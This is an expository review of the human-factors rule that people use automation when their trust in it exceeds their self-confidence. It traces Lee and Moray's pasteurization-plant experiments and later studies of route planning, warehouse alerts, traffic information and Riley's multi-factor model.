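# Does the trust versus self-confidence rule of automation use hold beyond process control?

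## The rule and the experiments it came from

The trust versus self-confidence rule is the hypothesis that people hand a task to automation to the extent that their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in doing the task by hand. Automation here means any device that does all or part of a job that a person used to do. The rule belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and it grew out of experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray ran at the University of Illinois in the early 1990s.

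Lee and Moray's experiments used the controls of a simulated factory. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern among people who plan routes, fly aircraft, inspect products, share work with a colleague or take advice from an AI system. They disagree about how far it extends. Some hold that it applies wherever a person is free to choose who does a task. Others think that risk, uncertainty and habit matter as much as trust and self-confidence. A third view is that people who receive advice blend the machine's judgement with their own rather than choosing between the two.

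### Supervising a pasteurization plant

When automatic controllers take over an industrial process, the operator changes from an active controller, who sets the pumps and heaters directly, to a supervisory controller, who decides how much to leave to the automation and when to step in. Lee and Moray noted in 1992 that dividing the work badly can harm the performance of the whole system. Earlier research had suggested that the division depends partly on how much operators trust the automatic controllers, and Lee and Moray set out to follow that trust over time.

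Their test bed was a computer simulation of a pasteurization plant. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version, Pasteurizer II, which processes orange juice. It uses realistic heat transfer equations, with time lags and feedback loops like those of a real plant. The operator monitors and adjusts a feedstock pump, a steam pump and a heater, trying to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling any. The operator can use automatic control, manual control or any mixture of the two.

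In the 1992 experiment, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). They could set each of the two pumps and the heater to manual or automatic. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40, which made the pump respond inaccurately. Participants rated their trust after every trial. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues' review for European air traffic management, *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), quotes a typical question, "Overall, how much do you trust the system?", with a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely").

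Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after faults, but it did not depend only on the pump's current state. Lewis, Sycara and Walker report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that under continual faults, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered although the faults continued. Lee and Moray captured this with a time-series model, in which a quantity's present value depends partly on earlier values. Trust after a given trial depended on the plant's current performance and the size of any fault, and also on recent performance, recent faults and the operator's existing trust.

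A rating of this kind measures an attitude, whereas reliance is the behaviour of handing the machine the task or acting on its output. Lee and See write in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. In their example, operators trust a controller and intend to use it but have no time to engage it.

The 1992 experiment had only 18 participants and found weak correlations between trust and use, which Patton (2023) tabulates in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Trust alone therefore did not explain who switched to automatic control and when. After analysing in detail how the operators responded to faults, Lee and Moray proposed that the choice depends on both trust in the automatic controllers and self-confidence in one's ability to control the plant manually. This would explain why an operator might run a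 pump by hand despite thinking highly of the automatic controller, because she thinks she can do better, or leave a controller she thinks poorly of switched on, because she thinks she would do worse.

Self-confidence here means a person's belief that she can do a given task well, unaided, at that moment. Gao and Lee distinguish it from self-efficacy, which they treat as an enduring personality trait. The difference matters for the rule because only a belief that changes from trial to trial could help explain choices that also change from trial to trial.

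### From a proposal to a model

Lee tested the proposal in his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which reports four experiments on the simulated plant. One tracked the rise and fall of trust and showed that the effects of both transient and continuous faults spread over several trials. The next examined trust and self-confidence together and produced the result behind the rule's reputation. A time-series model that combined the two ratings with individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used each of the plant's three automatic controllers. A third experiment repeated the finding under different fault conditions. The last showed that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Lee and Moray published the model in a 1994 journal article, which is the starting point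 for most later work on the rule.

In words, as Gao and Lee summarize it, an operator's use of automatic control depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence, on how much she used automatic control before, and on a bias of her own. A simplified equation is

$$U_t = a\,U_{t-1} + b\,(T_t - S_t) + B + e_t$$

where $U_t$ is the use of automatic control on trial $t$, $T_t$ is trust, $S_t$ is self-confidence and $B$ is the operator's bias, a constant that differs from one person to the next. The term $e_t$ is noise, meaning whatever the model leaves unexplained. The number $a$ sets how strongly past use carries over, and $b$ sets how strongly the gap between the ratings pulls on the choice. The reported percentages describe the fit of the whole model, with past use and bias included, so they do not give the share that trust minus self-confidence explains on its own.

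The parts interact as follows in an invented example. Let $U$ run from −1 (a whole trial under manual control) to +1 (a whole trial under automatic control), so that 0 is an even split. Let $a$ be 0.5 and $b$ be 0.1, and ignore the noise. Two operators have each just divided a trial evenly, and both now rate their trust at 7 and their self-confidence at 5. For the operator with no bias, $U$ is 0.1 × 2 = +0.2, which means 60% of the next trial is in automatic. The other operator has a bias of −0.4, so her $U$ is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and she uses automatic control for only 40% of the trial even though she rated her trust two points above her self-confidence.

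If the ratings stay the same, the gap between the two operators' use of the automation widens, because use on each trial affects use on the next, until they settle at 70% and 30%. The biased operator would settle at 50% only if her trust exceeded her self-confidence by four points.

Past use can also delay a change in current use. Suppose the unbiased operator has just spent a whole trial in automatic and now rates herself one point above the machine. The equation gives 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4, so she still leaves the plant in automatic for 70% of the trial, and her use does not fall below half until two trials later. Gao and Lee call this carry-over "inertia" and find it in both trust and reliance.

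The biases improved the fit, but in Lee's third experiment they also corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation, which he had not used to estimate them. They could also be harmful. Lee and Moray's *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (1992) examined how people behaved before severe accidents in the simulated plant. Operators switched to manual control when a fault ruled out automatic control, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance spoiled their manual control, and operators persisted by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Effort does not explain the difference, since engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command. Lee and Moray concluded that the operators had a bias towards persisting with manual control. More generally, manual bias is a tendency to do the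 task oneself even when the ratings favour the machine.

Not every group of operators leans that way. In their simulation of Pasteurizer II, Gao and Lee gave the operators an initial preference for automatic control because the data suggested one. Each trial began in automatic mode, which may partly explain the preference.

### Three versions of the rule

Later authors restate the rule at different strengths. Patton says that people use automation more to the extent that trust outweighs self-confidence. Lewis and colleagues say more starkly that operators used automation when trust was higher than self-confidence and manual control when trust was lower. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the other.

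The direction version is the weakest. Under it, use rises with trust and falls with self-confidence, but the size of each effect is unspecified. A researcher could test it by comparing people who have equal self-confidence but different levels of trust in the machine, and then people who have equal trust but different levels of self-confidence. The version fails if use does not rise with trust in the first comparison or does not fall with self-confidence in the second. It could fail in only one of the two, for example if trust affected use and self-confidence did not.

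Under the difference version, a difference score (trust minus self-confidence) predicts use better than either rating alone. An operator who rates trust at 8 and self-confidence at 6 gets the same score as one who rates them at 4 and 2, so this version implies that the two should use the automation about equally, other things being equal. If either rating alone predicted use as well as the score did, that would be evidence against this version. A study can therefore provide evidence for the direction version and against the difference version. Both ratings might affect use in the expected direction, while one has so little influence that including it in the score adds more noise than information.

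In the strongest version of the rule, the switching-point version, people change from manual to automatic control when their ratings of trust and self-confidence are equal, and little else matters. This version would be false if people regularly waited until trust was several points higher, or if the switching point moved when the stakes rose or the work became harder while the ratings stayed the same. Task load and perceived workload are separate measures of difficulty. Task load is how demanding the task is by an outside standard, such as the number of objects to track, and perceived workload is how demanding the person says it is.

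Lee's own model already fits poorly with the switching-point version of the rule. If a bias and past use both help to predict the choice, then equal ratings of trust and self-confidence do not mark the same switching point for everyone, or even for one person on different days. Gao and Lee's later model departs from that version in another way. It defines an operator's preference as trust minus self-confidence, as the rule suggests, but its simulated operator switches from automatic to manual only when self-confidence exceeds trust by a set margin, and switches back only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same margin.

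They compared the model with data from 24 people who ran Pasteurizer II, most of whom stayed in one mode for a whole trial. With the threshold at zero, as in the pure switching-point version, the simulated operators switched back and forth within a trial. In one experimental condition, the model accounted for 6% of the variance with that threshold and 79% with a threshold fitted to the data. Some of that gain comes from tuning the threshold, but tuning alone probably doesn't explain so large a difference. The difference between the ratings can therefore drive the choice even if operators don't switch at the point where the ratings are equal.

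### Switching a machine on and taking its advice

The pasteurization operators decided whether to use the automatic controller at all. Patton calls this kind of automation discretionary, and her examples range from alarm clocks to self-driving cars. Much other research studies advice situations, in which the machine always gives a cue or recommendation and the person makes the final decision. Alarms, diagnostic aids and AI systems that suggest answers work this way.

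Reliance means something different in the two cases. In an on/off choice, researchers can measure it as the share of time the machine is in control. With advice, they usually measure how often the person agrees with the machine, but someone who ignored the recommendation and reached the same answer alone would also count as having agreed. Kelly and colleagues raise a related problem for air traffic control, where a controller may have a tool open but disregard what it displays.

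People also learn about the machine differently. Gao and Lee contrast a radar, whose performance an air traffic controller can watch without using its information, with a photocopier's automatic sorter, which people can judge only by using it. An operator who distrusts automation like the sorter and switches it off stops getting evidence that might change her mind. Someone who receives a recommendation on every trial keeps getting that evidence, as long as she later learns whether the recommendation was right.

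The equation also assumes that the operator must choose between automatic and manual control, but advice need not force such a choice. While a pump runs in automatic, the operator is not controlling it by hand, so more time in one mode means less in the other. A person who receives advice can form her own judgement first, look at the machine's, and settle somewhere between them. Trust and self-confidence might then determine how much weight she gives each judgement, rather than which one she uses.

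## The case that the rule holds wherever people choose who does the task

Trust is in effect a person's forecast of how well the machine will do a task, and self-confidence is her forecast of how well she would do it herself. Someone who wants the task done well has good reason to compare the two and choose the better one. This reasoning applies to any task that either could do, as long as the person is free to choose between them. If it explains what Lee and Moray's operators did in process control, the same pattern should appear in many other kinds of work.

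In the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998), Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz compared a driver who receives automated route advice with an operator who controls an industrial process. Both can let the automation decide or decide for themselves, and the researchers thought the two choices were very similar in form.

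If the rule holds generally, it would also help explain why trust alone predicts behaviour so badly. Patton collected published correlations between people's rated trust in a machine and how much they used it or agreed with it. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted average of 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. If people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves, a study that measures only trust leaves out half of the comparison.

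A weak correlation doesn't show that self-confidence is the missing factor, since there could be many others. Three studies outside process control give more direct evidence because they measured both trust and self-confidence.

### Planning routes when both modes make errors

De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) had each participant plan ten routes by hand, leave ten to an automatic planner, and choose between the two modes for the last six. The experimenters varied each mode's error rate between participants, so some had a worse planner than others, and some saw more of their own routes go wrong.

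An experimenter who changes the error rates can move trust and self-confidence separately and see whether people's choices change with them. This has an advantage over only measuring the two ratings, because people who differ in self-confidence may also differ in skill, caution or experience with computers, and any of these could affect how much they use a machine.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, a study of trust in machine translation, describe how De Vries and colleagues' participants also staked credits on the quality of each route, knowing that their total would affect their pay. De Vries and colleagues treated the stakes and the free choices as measures of trust alongside the ratings. That is reasonable for some purposes, but if choosing the machine counts as trusting it, the rule becomes true by definition. The informative comparison is therefore between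 the ratings and the six choices.

Trust fell when the automatic planner made more errors, and self-confidence fell to a lesser extent when there were more errors in manual mode. Trust minus self-confidence was a good predictor of how often participants chose the automatic planner in the six free trials. Patton adds that participants chose it more often when it was more reliable.

The uneven effect of errors is plausible. People come to an experiment with years of evidence about their own abilities and none about the planner, so ten bad routes should change their opinion of the planner more. They may also find it easier to excuse their own mistakes. Under the rule, people would therefore abandon a failing machine sooner than their own failing efforts, much as Lee and Moray's operators persisted with manual control after it had stopped working.

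It also leaves the trust half of the rule with firmer experimental support than the self-confidence half. A worse planner reduced trust and reduced use of the planner, as the rule predicts. The rule would also predict that poor manual results lower self-confidence and so increase use of the planner, but Patton reports that participants who did worse by hand were no more likely to choose it. A defender of the rule can reply that people act on their beliefs about their skill, which may be wrong. Victor Riley's 1995 work, which Patton also reviews, supports that reply, because self-confidence ratings influenced the use of automation even though they were a poor guide to competence.

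*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that people's ability to do a task unaided was related to how they adjusted their trust in the machine. The paper argues that, since self-confidence and ability tend to go together, self-confidence and trust are probably not independent. The difference between them could still predict choices, but a change in self-confidence might affect use partly by changing trust. A researcher could not then fully separate the two ratings' contributions.

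According to Martindale and Carpuat, participants also preferred manual mode, all else being equal. They may have rated their own planning above the machine's even when the two did equally well, in which case the rule would hold perfectly and the bias would be in the ratings. Or they may have chosen manual mode even when they rated the machine as highly as themselves, perhaps because they enjoyed planning or wanted to feel responsible for the result. Only the second would be manual bias in the sense of a preference that the ratings don't capture, and only it would contradict the switching-point version. Later summaries tend to omit this distinction. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, for example, cites the experiment as evidence for a simple switch where the ratings cross, which leaves no room for a separate preference.

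The order of the two modes also mattered. Patton reports that trust minus self-confidence was lower among participants who started with the automatic planner than among those who started by hand. Elsewhere she says that trust and self-confidence were closer together in the automation-first group. Both descriptions can be true only if trust was higher than self-confidence in the manual-first group, which is a little surprising because participants generally preferred manual mode. On either description, early experience changed how trust compared with self-confidence. That is compatible with the rule, which allows anything to influence the ratings as long as the ratings then drive the choice.

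### Switching on an alert in a simulated warehouse

In her first experiment, Patton tested the rule with a larger group and a simpler choice. She recruited 155 undergraduates, excluded five, and had the rest run two warehouse tasks side by side on one screen. In one task, a truck took 19 to 29 seconds to fill with packages, and the student then had three seconds to click a button to dispatch it. In the other, the student had four seconds to match an incoming package's barcode to one of four options.

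An alert could help with the trucks by displaying "DISPATCH" in large red letters when it classified a truck as full, but the student still had to click the button. The alert was 86% reliable. In every 15 trials, it missed one full truck and gave one false alarm. False alarms occurred only when the truck was at least three-quarters full.

Each student worked one block with the alert and one without it, then chose whether to have it on for all of a third block. Students repeated this sequence at a second level of difficulty, so each made two yes/no choices. Patton varied the difficulty by making the barcodes look more or less alike. Students rated their trust and self-confidence from 1 to 10 after each choice, so that the questions would not influence it.

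She then compared students who never switched the alert on with those who did so once or twice. Students who never used it trusted it less than the others did, but trust did not differ between those who used it once and those who used it twice. Self-confidence was highest among students who never used the alert and lowest among those who used it twice. The gap between self-confidence and trust was ordered the same way, and it was much larger among students who never used the alert than in either other group.

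Patton's statistics allow a rough comparison of how well each measure separated the three groups. She used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone on a measure and checks whether the ranks differ between groups. The test statistic was 7.99 for trust, 13.87 for self-confidence and 19.33 for the difference between them. Dividing each statistic by one less than the number of students gives the approximate share of the variation in ranks associated with group membership, which is 5% for trust, 9% for self-confidence and 13% for the difference.

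The difference version predicts that ordering. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because Patton did not test whether the difference score did significantly better than self-confidence alone. She also did not enter the two ratings separately in one model, which would have shown whether they deserve the equal weight that subtraction gives them. They may not, since trust separated students who never used the alert from everyone else, while self-confidence also separated occasional from consistent users. Perhaps students needed some minimum of trust to try the alert at all, and after that their opinion of their own ability mattered more.

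The results for difficulty also fit the view that the choice depends on beliefs. With harder barcodes, students matched 81% of packages instead of 93%, dispatched 57% of trucks on time instead of 63%, and rated their workload higher. Their self-confidence with the trucks did not change significantly, and neither did their use of the alert, which 60% switched on at one level of difficulty and 55% at the other. If use depends on trust and self-confidence, and neither changed, use should not have changed either. This support is fairly weak because the alert did not help with the barcode task, which was the one made harder. Patton's later experiments made the automated task itself harder or changed how hard it seemed.

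The results fit the switching-point version of the rule less well. Students' average self-confidence was 6.55 in the easy condition and 6.33 in the difficult one, about one point above their average trust in the alert (5.49 and 5.35), yet more than half of them switched it on. If people changed modes where the two ratings were equal, one would expect most of these students to have left it off.

However, averages can mislead here. If 57% of students rated the alert one point above themselves and the other 43% rated themselves 3.7 points above the alert, the group's average self-rating would be about one point higher than its rating of the alert, but every student could still be following the switching-point version exactly. The very large gap among students who never used the alert is some evidence for this. Settling the question would require a count of the students who switched the alert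 on while rating themselves higher.

The scales may not be comparable either. The trust score came from four questions about the alert, taken from Lee and Moray, while the self-confidence score came from asking students about dispatching trucks by hand. A 6 on one scale need not stand for the same expected performance as a 6 on the other. Let $p_A$ be the success rate a student expects from the alert and $p_M$ the rate she expects from herself, and suppose she turns these into ratings as follows:

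$$T = c_T + k\,p_A, \qquad S = c_S + k\,p_M$$

Here $k$ is the number of points by which a rating rises as the expected rate goes from 0 to 1, and $c_T$ and $c_S$ are her starting points on the two scales. If she switches when she expects equal performance ($p_A = p_M$), she switches at $T - S = c_T - c_S$. A student who rates machines 1.5 points lower than herself for the same performance would switch at $T - S = -1.5$. If she rated the alert one point below herself, she would still turn it on, because she would expect it to do slightly better than she would.

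An offset like this doesn't affect the difference version, because a larger $T - S$ still means more reason to use the machine. It can also reconcile the switching-point version with the data, but if the offset can take any value, almost any observed switching point fits, and the claim that people switch at equality no longer predicts anything about their ratings. A researcher would have to measure the offset separately, for instance by asking students to forecast how many trucks out of 15 they and the alert would each get right. If $k$ also differed between the scales, subtraction would be wrong too, and each rating would need its own weight.

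A simpler explanation is that the alert, which students in Patton's experiment could turn on or off, advised them rather than replacing them. Unlike an operator with a pump in automatic, a student who switched on the alert could keep watching the truck and ignore the red letters when they looked wrong. She might think she was better than the alert and still expect to do better with it than without it. The rule's central comparison, between the machine alone and the person alone, doesn't quite match the options she had.

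The effect of order is harder to reconcile with the rule. Students who began by hand chose the alert more often than those who began with it. Patton had expected the reverse, because she thought students who began with the alert would grow used to it. Her explanation is that working unaided first made the alert's benefit easier to notice. If so, one might expect trust to be closer to self-confidence in the group that began by hand, but the gap was almost the same in both groups. Self-confidence exceeded trust by 1.00 points among students who began by hand and by 1.03 points among those who began with the alert.

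Order changed the gap between the ratings in the route-planning experiment, but in the warehouse experiment it changed the choice and not the gap. The warehouse result counts against the claim that little besides the two ratings matters, but it shouldn't be given too much weight. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.04) in an experiment with many comparisons, and it went against Patton's prediction.

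### Traffic information in a familiar and an unfamiliar city

Local knowledge is another way to test the self-confidence half of the rule. A driver should feel more confident about finding her way in her own city than in a strange one, while the quality of the traffic information can stay the same. Earlier simulator studies had produced conflicting results on whether familiarity matters. In 1991, Bonsall and Parry found that drivers accepted less advice as they got to know a road network, but Allen and colleagues found that familiarity made no difference to drivers' choice of route. The results were hard to compare because Bonsall and Parry had used an invented network and Allen and colleagues a real one.

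Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz, in the Federal Highway Administration report, matched the two settings more closely. They tested 48 drivers who knew Seattle, using a simulator with a touch-screen map and video of the road ahead. Some trips ran from downtown Seattle to a shopping mall in Bellevue. The others took place in "New City", which the researchers assembled from footage of roads elsewhere in north-west Washington. New City had the same road network as Seattle, but the researchers rotated the map 90 degrees so that drivers would not recognize it.

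Each driver made four trips, two in each city, and each trip covered seven stretches of road. The traffic information was always right on the first two trips. On the last two, half the drivers got wrong information for two of the seven stretches (71% accurate), and the rest got wrong information for four (43% accurate). After every stretch, drivers rated their trust in the system and their self-confidence from 0 to 100.

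Drivers started each trip with a potential bonus of $15. They lost small amounts for choosing a slower stretch of road and half of whatever remained each time they ran into heavy traffic. The simulator made them request the traffic report for a stretch before they could drive it, but they could ignore the report. This was closer to receiving advice than to the on/off choice in Lee and Moray's plant.

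Drivers had more self-confidence in Seattle than in the unfamiliar New City (76.6 versus 71.7), but familiarity had no overall effect on trust. Trust minus self-confidence was therefore higher in New City, so the rule predicts that drivers should use the information more there.

The penalties suggest that drivers relied less on accurate traffic reports in Seattle than in New City. With perfectly accurate information, they lost an average of $10.34 per trip in Seattle and $8.67 in New City. These trips give the cleanest comparison because drivers can avoid heavy traffic by acting on accurate reports, so larger losses suggest that they are neglecting the reports. When the reports contain errors, following them can also cost money, and the penalty no longer measures reliance. Drivers requested about as many reports in both cities (32.3 in Seattle and 29.8 in New City, not a significant difference),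 so they apparently received the same information in Seattle but used it less.

All of this fits the idea that local knowledge raises self-confidence, which makes people less willing to follow advice. But Kantowitz and colleagues did not test that explanation or report whether the drivers whose self-confidence rose most in Seattle also lost the most money there. A gap of five points on a 100-point scale may also be too small to explain the whole effect.

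Local knowledge might also affect whether drivers rely on a traffic report without changing their general self-confidence. A driver who remembers that a particular bridge is usually jammed has a reason to doubt a report of light traffic there, however confident she is in general. Kantowitz and colleagues similarly suggest that drivers in a familiar place may rely more on their own mental picture of the traffic, or may average that picture with the new report. A driver who averaged the two would not be choosing between the system and herself.

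Drivers' trust in the system fell after wrong reports and recovered after later correct ones, and it was lower overall when the information was 43% accurate than when it was 71% accurate. In the 43% group, trust fell below self-confidence on the last two trips. When the researchers separated the results by city, trust was below self-confidence only in Seattle with the less accurate information. They inferred that these drivers would prefer their own solutions to the system's.

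The drivers' behaviour doesn't clearly confirm that inference. When the information was inaccurate, they requested more reports (34.8 against 27.3), and their routes were less likely to match the ones they had marked before each trip as the routes they expected to take (47.5% against 64.6%). If they had given up on the system and gone back to their own judgement, one might have expected fewer requests and a closer match. A false report of heavy traffic can push a driver off her planned route only if she believes it, so some of these departures may mean that drivers kept relying on a system they had come to distrust. Others may have been attempts to recover after a bad report. Neither measure shows that drivers switched to "manual" where the rating gap changed sign.

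The difference score was also less reliable than its parts. The two accuracy groups' difference scores diverged during the second trip, when both groups were still receiving perfect information, but their trust ratings did not. Kantowitz and colleagues warned that this is a known weakness of difference scores, which combine the random error in both ratings.

### What the studies support

All three studies give some support to the direction version. The strongest support comes from the route-planning experiment, where the experimenters changed the machine's error rate and both trust and use changed in response. Patton found the expected relation in students for both trust and self-confidence, but she grouped the students by the choices they made, so other differences between them could have contributed. The driving study is only consistent with the direction version, because its ratings and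 penalties varied together across conditions but nobody checked whether they were related for individual drivers.

The best evidence for the difference version is that trust minus self-confidence predicted the six free choices well in de Vries and colleagues' experiment and separated Patton's groups more sharply than either rating alone. The driving study does not really test this version, and it adds a reason for caution about the difference score.

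None of them clearly supports the switching-point version. De Vries and colleagues' participants leaned towards manual mode, whereas most of Patton's students used a machine that they rated, on average, below themselves. If both preferences are real, people depart from the point where trust equals self-confidence in opposite directions depending on the task, and correcting for general overconfidence would not be enough to bring the switch back to that point.

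## The case that risk, uncertainty and habit matter as much

People choosing between automation and manual control often consider more than which would perform better. A pilot may leave the autopilot on because she is tired, or take over because bad weather makes a mistake more dangerous. Victor Riley, a human factors researcher at the Honeywell Technology Center in Minneapolis, built his account of automation use around influences like these. He agreed that trust and self-confidence matter, but treated them as two factors among several.

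### Riley's model

Riley's first model, published in 1989, dealt with mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the machine can start an action. His later diagram links an operator's use of automation to trust, self-confidence, workload, risk, fatigue, the machine's accuracy and the operator's uncertainty about the machine's state (whether it is currently working properly). Riley drew solid lines where he had experimental data and dotted lines where he was proposing a link or expected it to vary from system to system.

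He also thought that the factors change one another's effects, so a given gap between trust and self-confidence might lead to different choices at different levels of risk. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) reviewed the evidence in *Humans and Automation* and concluded that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence automation use. They added that use is difficult to predict because the factors interact and people differ greatly.

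Some links in the diagram are compatible with the trust versus self-confidence rule. Lee and See borrow a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this framework, so a machine's accuracy can change how people use it by changing their beliefs about it and therefore their trust, as the rule would predict. Fatigue or the effort of switching the machine on could change behaviour without changing trust or self-confidence, which would count against the stronger versions of the rule.

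Some links also have more evidence than others. De Vries and colleagues' route-planning experiment supports the path from accuracy to trust to use. But *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes conflicting results on accuracy. Riley found in 1994 that people were more likely to over-rely on a more reliable system. In Dzindolet and colleagues' own work, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with an aid that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. They did not rely on the aid more when it was more accurate.

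The evidence on workload is weaker, since Riley himself found that harder tasks did not lead students to use automation more. Dzindolet and colleagues predict, but do not show, that tired operators will use automation more because doing another task by hand takes them more effort.

### Students and pilots

Riley tested parts of the model in experiments reported in his 1994 dissertation and a 1996 book chapter. People did a simple tracking task on a computer while classifying characters, and they could turn on automation to do the classifying. Like Lee and Moray's operators, they had an on/off choice. Riley varied conditions such as the difficulty of the work and the reliability of the automation.

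Dzindolet and colleagues report that students favoured manual control even when it was clearly not the best strategy. Airline pilots used the automation more than students did, although the task had little to do with flying. Failures did not reliably deter people from using the automation, and Parasuraman and Riley note that operators may keep relying on automation while it is failing.

Pilots may have used the automation more than students out of habit, since they work every day with automation that rarely fails. But that experience might also have led them to trust the machine more than students did, in which case the rule would predict the difference even if habit had no effect. Pilots also differ from students in age, training and attitude to procedures. A better test of habit would compare pilots and students who gave the same ratings of trust and self-confidence. If the pilots still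 used the automation more, those ratings could not explain the whole difference.

Self-confidence was a poor guide to actual skill in Riley's work, so someone who overrates her ability can follow the rule and still make the wrong choice. This makes the rule less useful as advice than as a description of behaviour.

A more serious problem is that Riley varied several factors at once. If an operator turns off automation that has become both less accurate and harder to judge the state of, the reason could be either change or the combination. Crossing the conditions would separate these effects, with some people using an inaccurate machine whose state is clear and others an accurate one whose state is unclear. Without that separation, the experiments support the general claim that many factors affect use better than they support any particular line in the diagram.

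*Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation* (Riley, 1995), written for people who design and certify flight decks, also discusses influences that have little to do with the operator's opinions: the complexity of the automation, the feedback it gives, who has final authority, and how control passes between pilot and machine. A pilot may think the automation would do better and still keep flying by hand because the handover is awkward. That effect would not appear in a laboratory task where one click changes the mode.

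### Habit and the wish to keep control

Dzindolet and colleagues point out that once Lee and Moray's operators had assigned a subsystem to one mode, they were unlikely to change it during that session, even after a fault.

Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that cognitive overhead, the mental effort of changing modes, can keep people in the mode they started in. People who begin by hand would then use automation too little, and people who begin in automatic would use it too much. Even where switching is physically easy, as it was in the pasteurization plant, an operator has to notice a reason to reconsider and work out whether the other mode would be better.

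This looks like habit, and the carry-over term in Lee's equation seems to capture it, but imperfect ratings could produce the same pattern. Suppose an operator's opinion of the machine changes slowly and her rating on each trial measures that opinion with some error. Her choice on the last trial then contains information about her opinion that her latest rating misses, so it helps predict her next choice even if she has no habit. Some of the "inertia" in the pasteurization data may therefore be trust and self-confidence that the questions failed to measure.

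The soldier-detection work shows a reluctance to hand over control more directly. In a 1999 version, students saw each photograph for about three-quarters of a second, decided whether it contained a soldier, and only then saw the aid's answer. After 200 photographs, they chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own.

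General suspicion of machines doesn't explain this well. Before starting, students had expected an automated aid to make only about 14 errors in 200 trials (93% accuracy). They may have lost faith in it when they saw it make mistakes, but the experimenters had also told the students their own error counts. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored the aid's decisions after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

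In one of the experiments, 23% of participants wrote that they chose as they did because they trusted the aid less than themselves, which matches the rule. Others gave reasons that the ratings would not capture. Nine of those working with an automated aid, about 17%, cited something like a moral obligation to rely on themselves. One student thought it more "fair" to earn coupons by her own performance. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that people also enjoy feeling in control.

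Among students who learned that they and the aid had made about equally many errors, 71% defended their choice by saying that they would earn no more by relying on the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that an illusion of control may explain why these students still chose themselves. But a person who sees two equal options has to pick one, and picking herself is consistent with the rule. The 81% who turned down a superior aid are much stronger evidence against the rule.

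Even so, the students' preference for their own decisions probably cost them little. A student who was wrong on 20% of photographs and had an aid that was wrong on 10% would expect $4.00 in coupons from her own decisions and $4.50 from the aid's. People may be willing to give up 50 cents to feel responsible for the result, but less willing when a mistake could hurt someone. If so, habit and manual bias might matter less as the stakes rise. Students were also less likely to reject the aid when they were shown its superior performance after each trial, at the end of the session or both, perhaps because some of them had not fully believed it was better.

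### Uncertainty and urgent faults

An operator often has to choose without knowing whether the machine is working. Let $q$ be the probability that it has failed, $p_{ok}$ its success rate when it works, and $p_{fail}$ its success rate when it doesn't. Its expected success rate is

$$p_A = (1-q)\,p_{ok} + q\,p_{fail}$$

Suppose a machine succeeds 95% of the time when it works and 20% when it has failed, and the operator thinks there is a 10% chance it has failed. Its expected success rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5%. If she expects to succeed 90% of the time by hand, she should take over, even though she thinks a working machine is better than she is. A light that reliably showed the machine was working would be enough to change her decision.

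In this example, uncertainty affects use only by changing expected performance, so it is compatible with the rule. Whether an experiment shows this depends on how it asks about trust. An operator asked how much she trusts the system overall may give a high rating because it usually works, then switch it off because she suspects a fault today. Uncertainty would then appear to affect use separately from trust. That apparent effect might disappear if she were asked how well she expects the system to do on the next trial.

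A machine's predictability can also matter apart from its average accuracy. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues, in which people did two flight tasks by hand while automation monitored a third. For some people the automation was always 87.5% accurate, and for others it was always 56.25% accurate. Both groups relied on it too much. People whose automation alternated between the two levels every ten minutes relied on it appropriately. Average accuracy doesn't easily explain the difference, because the varying system was more accurate overall than the one that stayed at 56.25%. However, the experiments measured how well people watched the automation, not whether they switched it on. Singh and colleagues thought the fluctuations had reduced people's trust and made them more vigilant, in which case this effect also works through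 trust.

Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) studied urgent faults, which put the operator under more pressure, and found that the reliability of the automation changed people's trust in it but not their self-confidence. This gives the rule some support, because the two ratings can evidently change separately, which they could not do if people simply felt more or less optimistic about the whole task. Under the rule, more reliable automation should therefore gain users by raising their trust, without changing their self-confidence. Dzindolet and colleagues cite the same experiment as one in which people were more likely to over-rely on the more reliable system.

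In a related paper, *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied automation that can change how much it does by itself and can take over the decision when time is short. Trust was higher when the automation was more reliable. It fell when the automation made an error, and also when the person disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was right.

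That last finding suggests one way self-confidence could change trust. An operator might be sure that a pipe is leaking when the real fault is in a sensor. The automation correctly leaves the pipe alone, but the more certain she is of her diagnosis, the more likely she is to think the automation has made a mistake and to trust it less.

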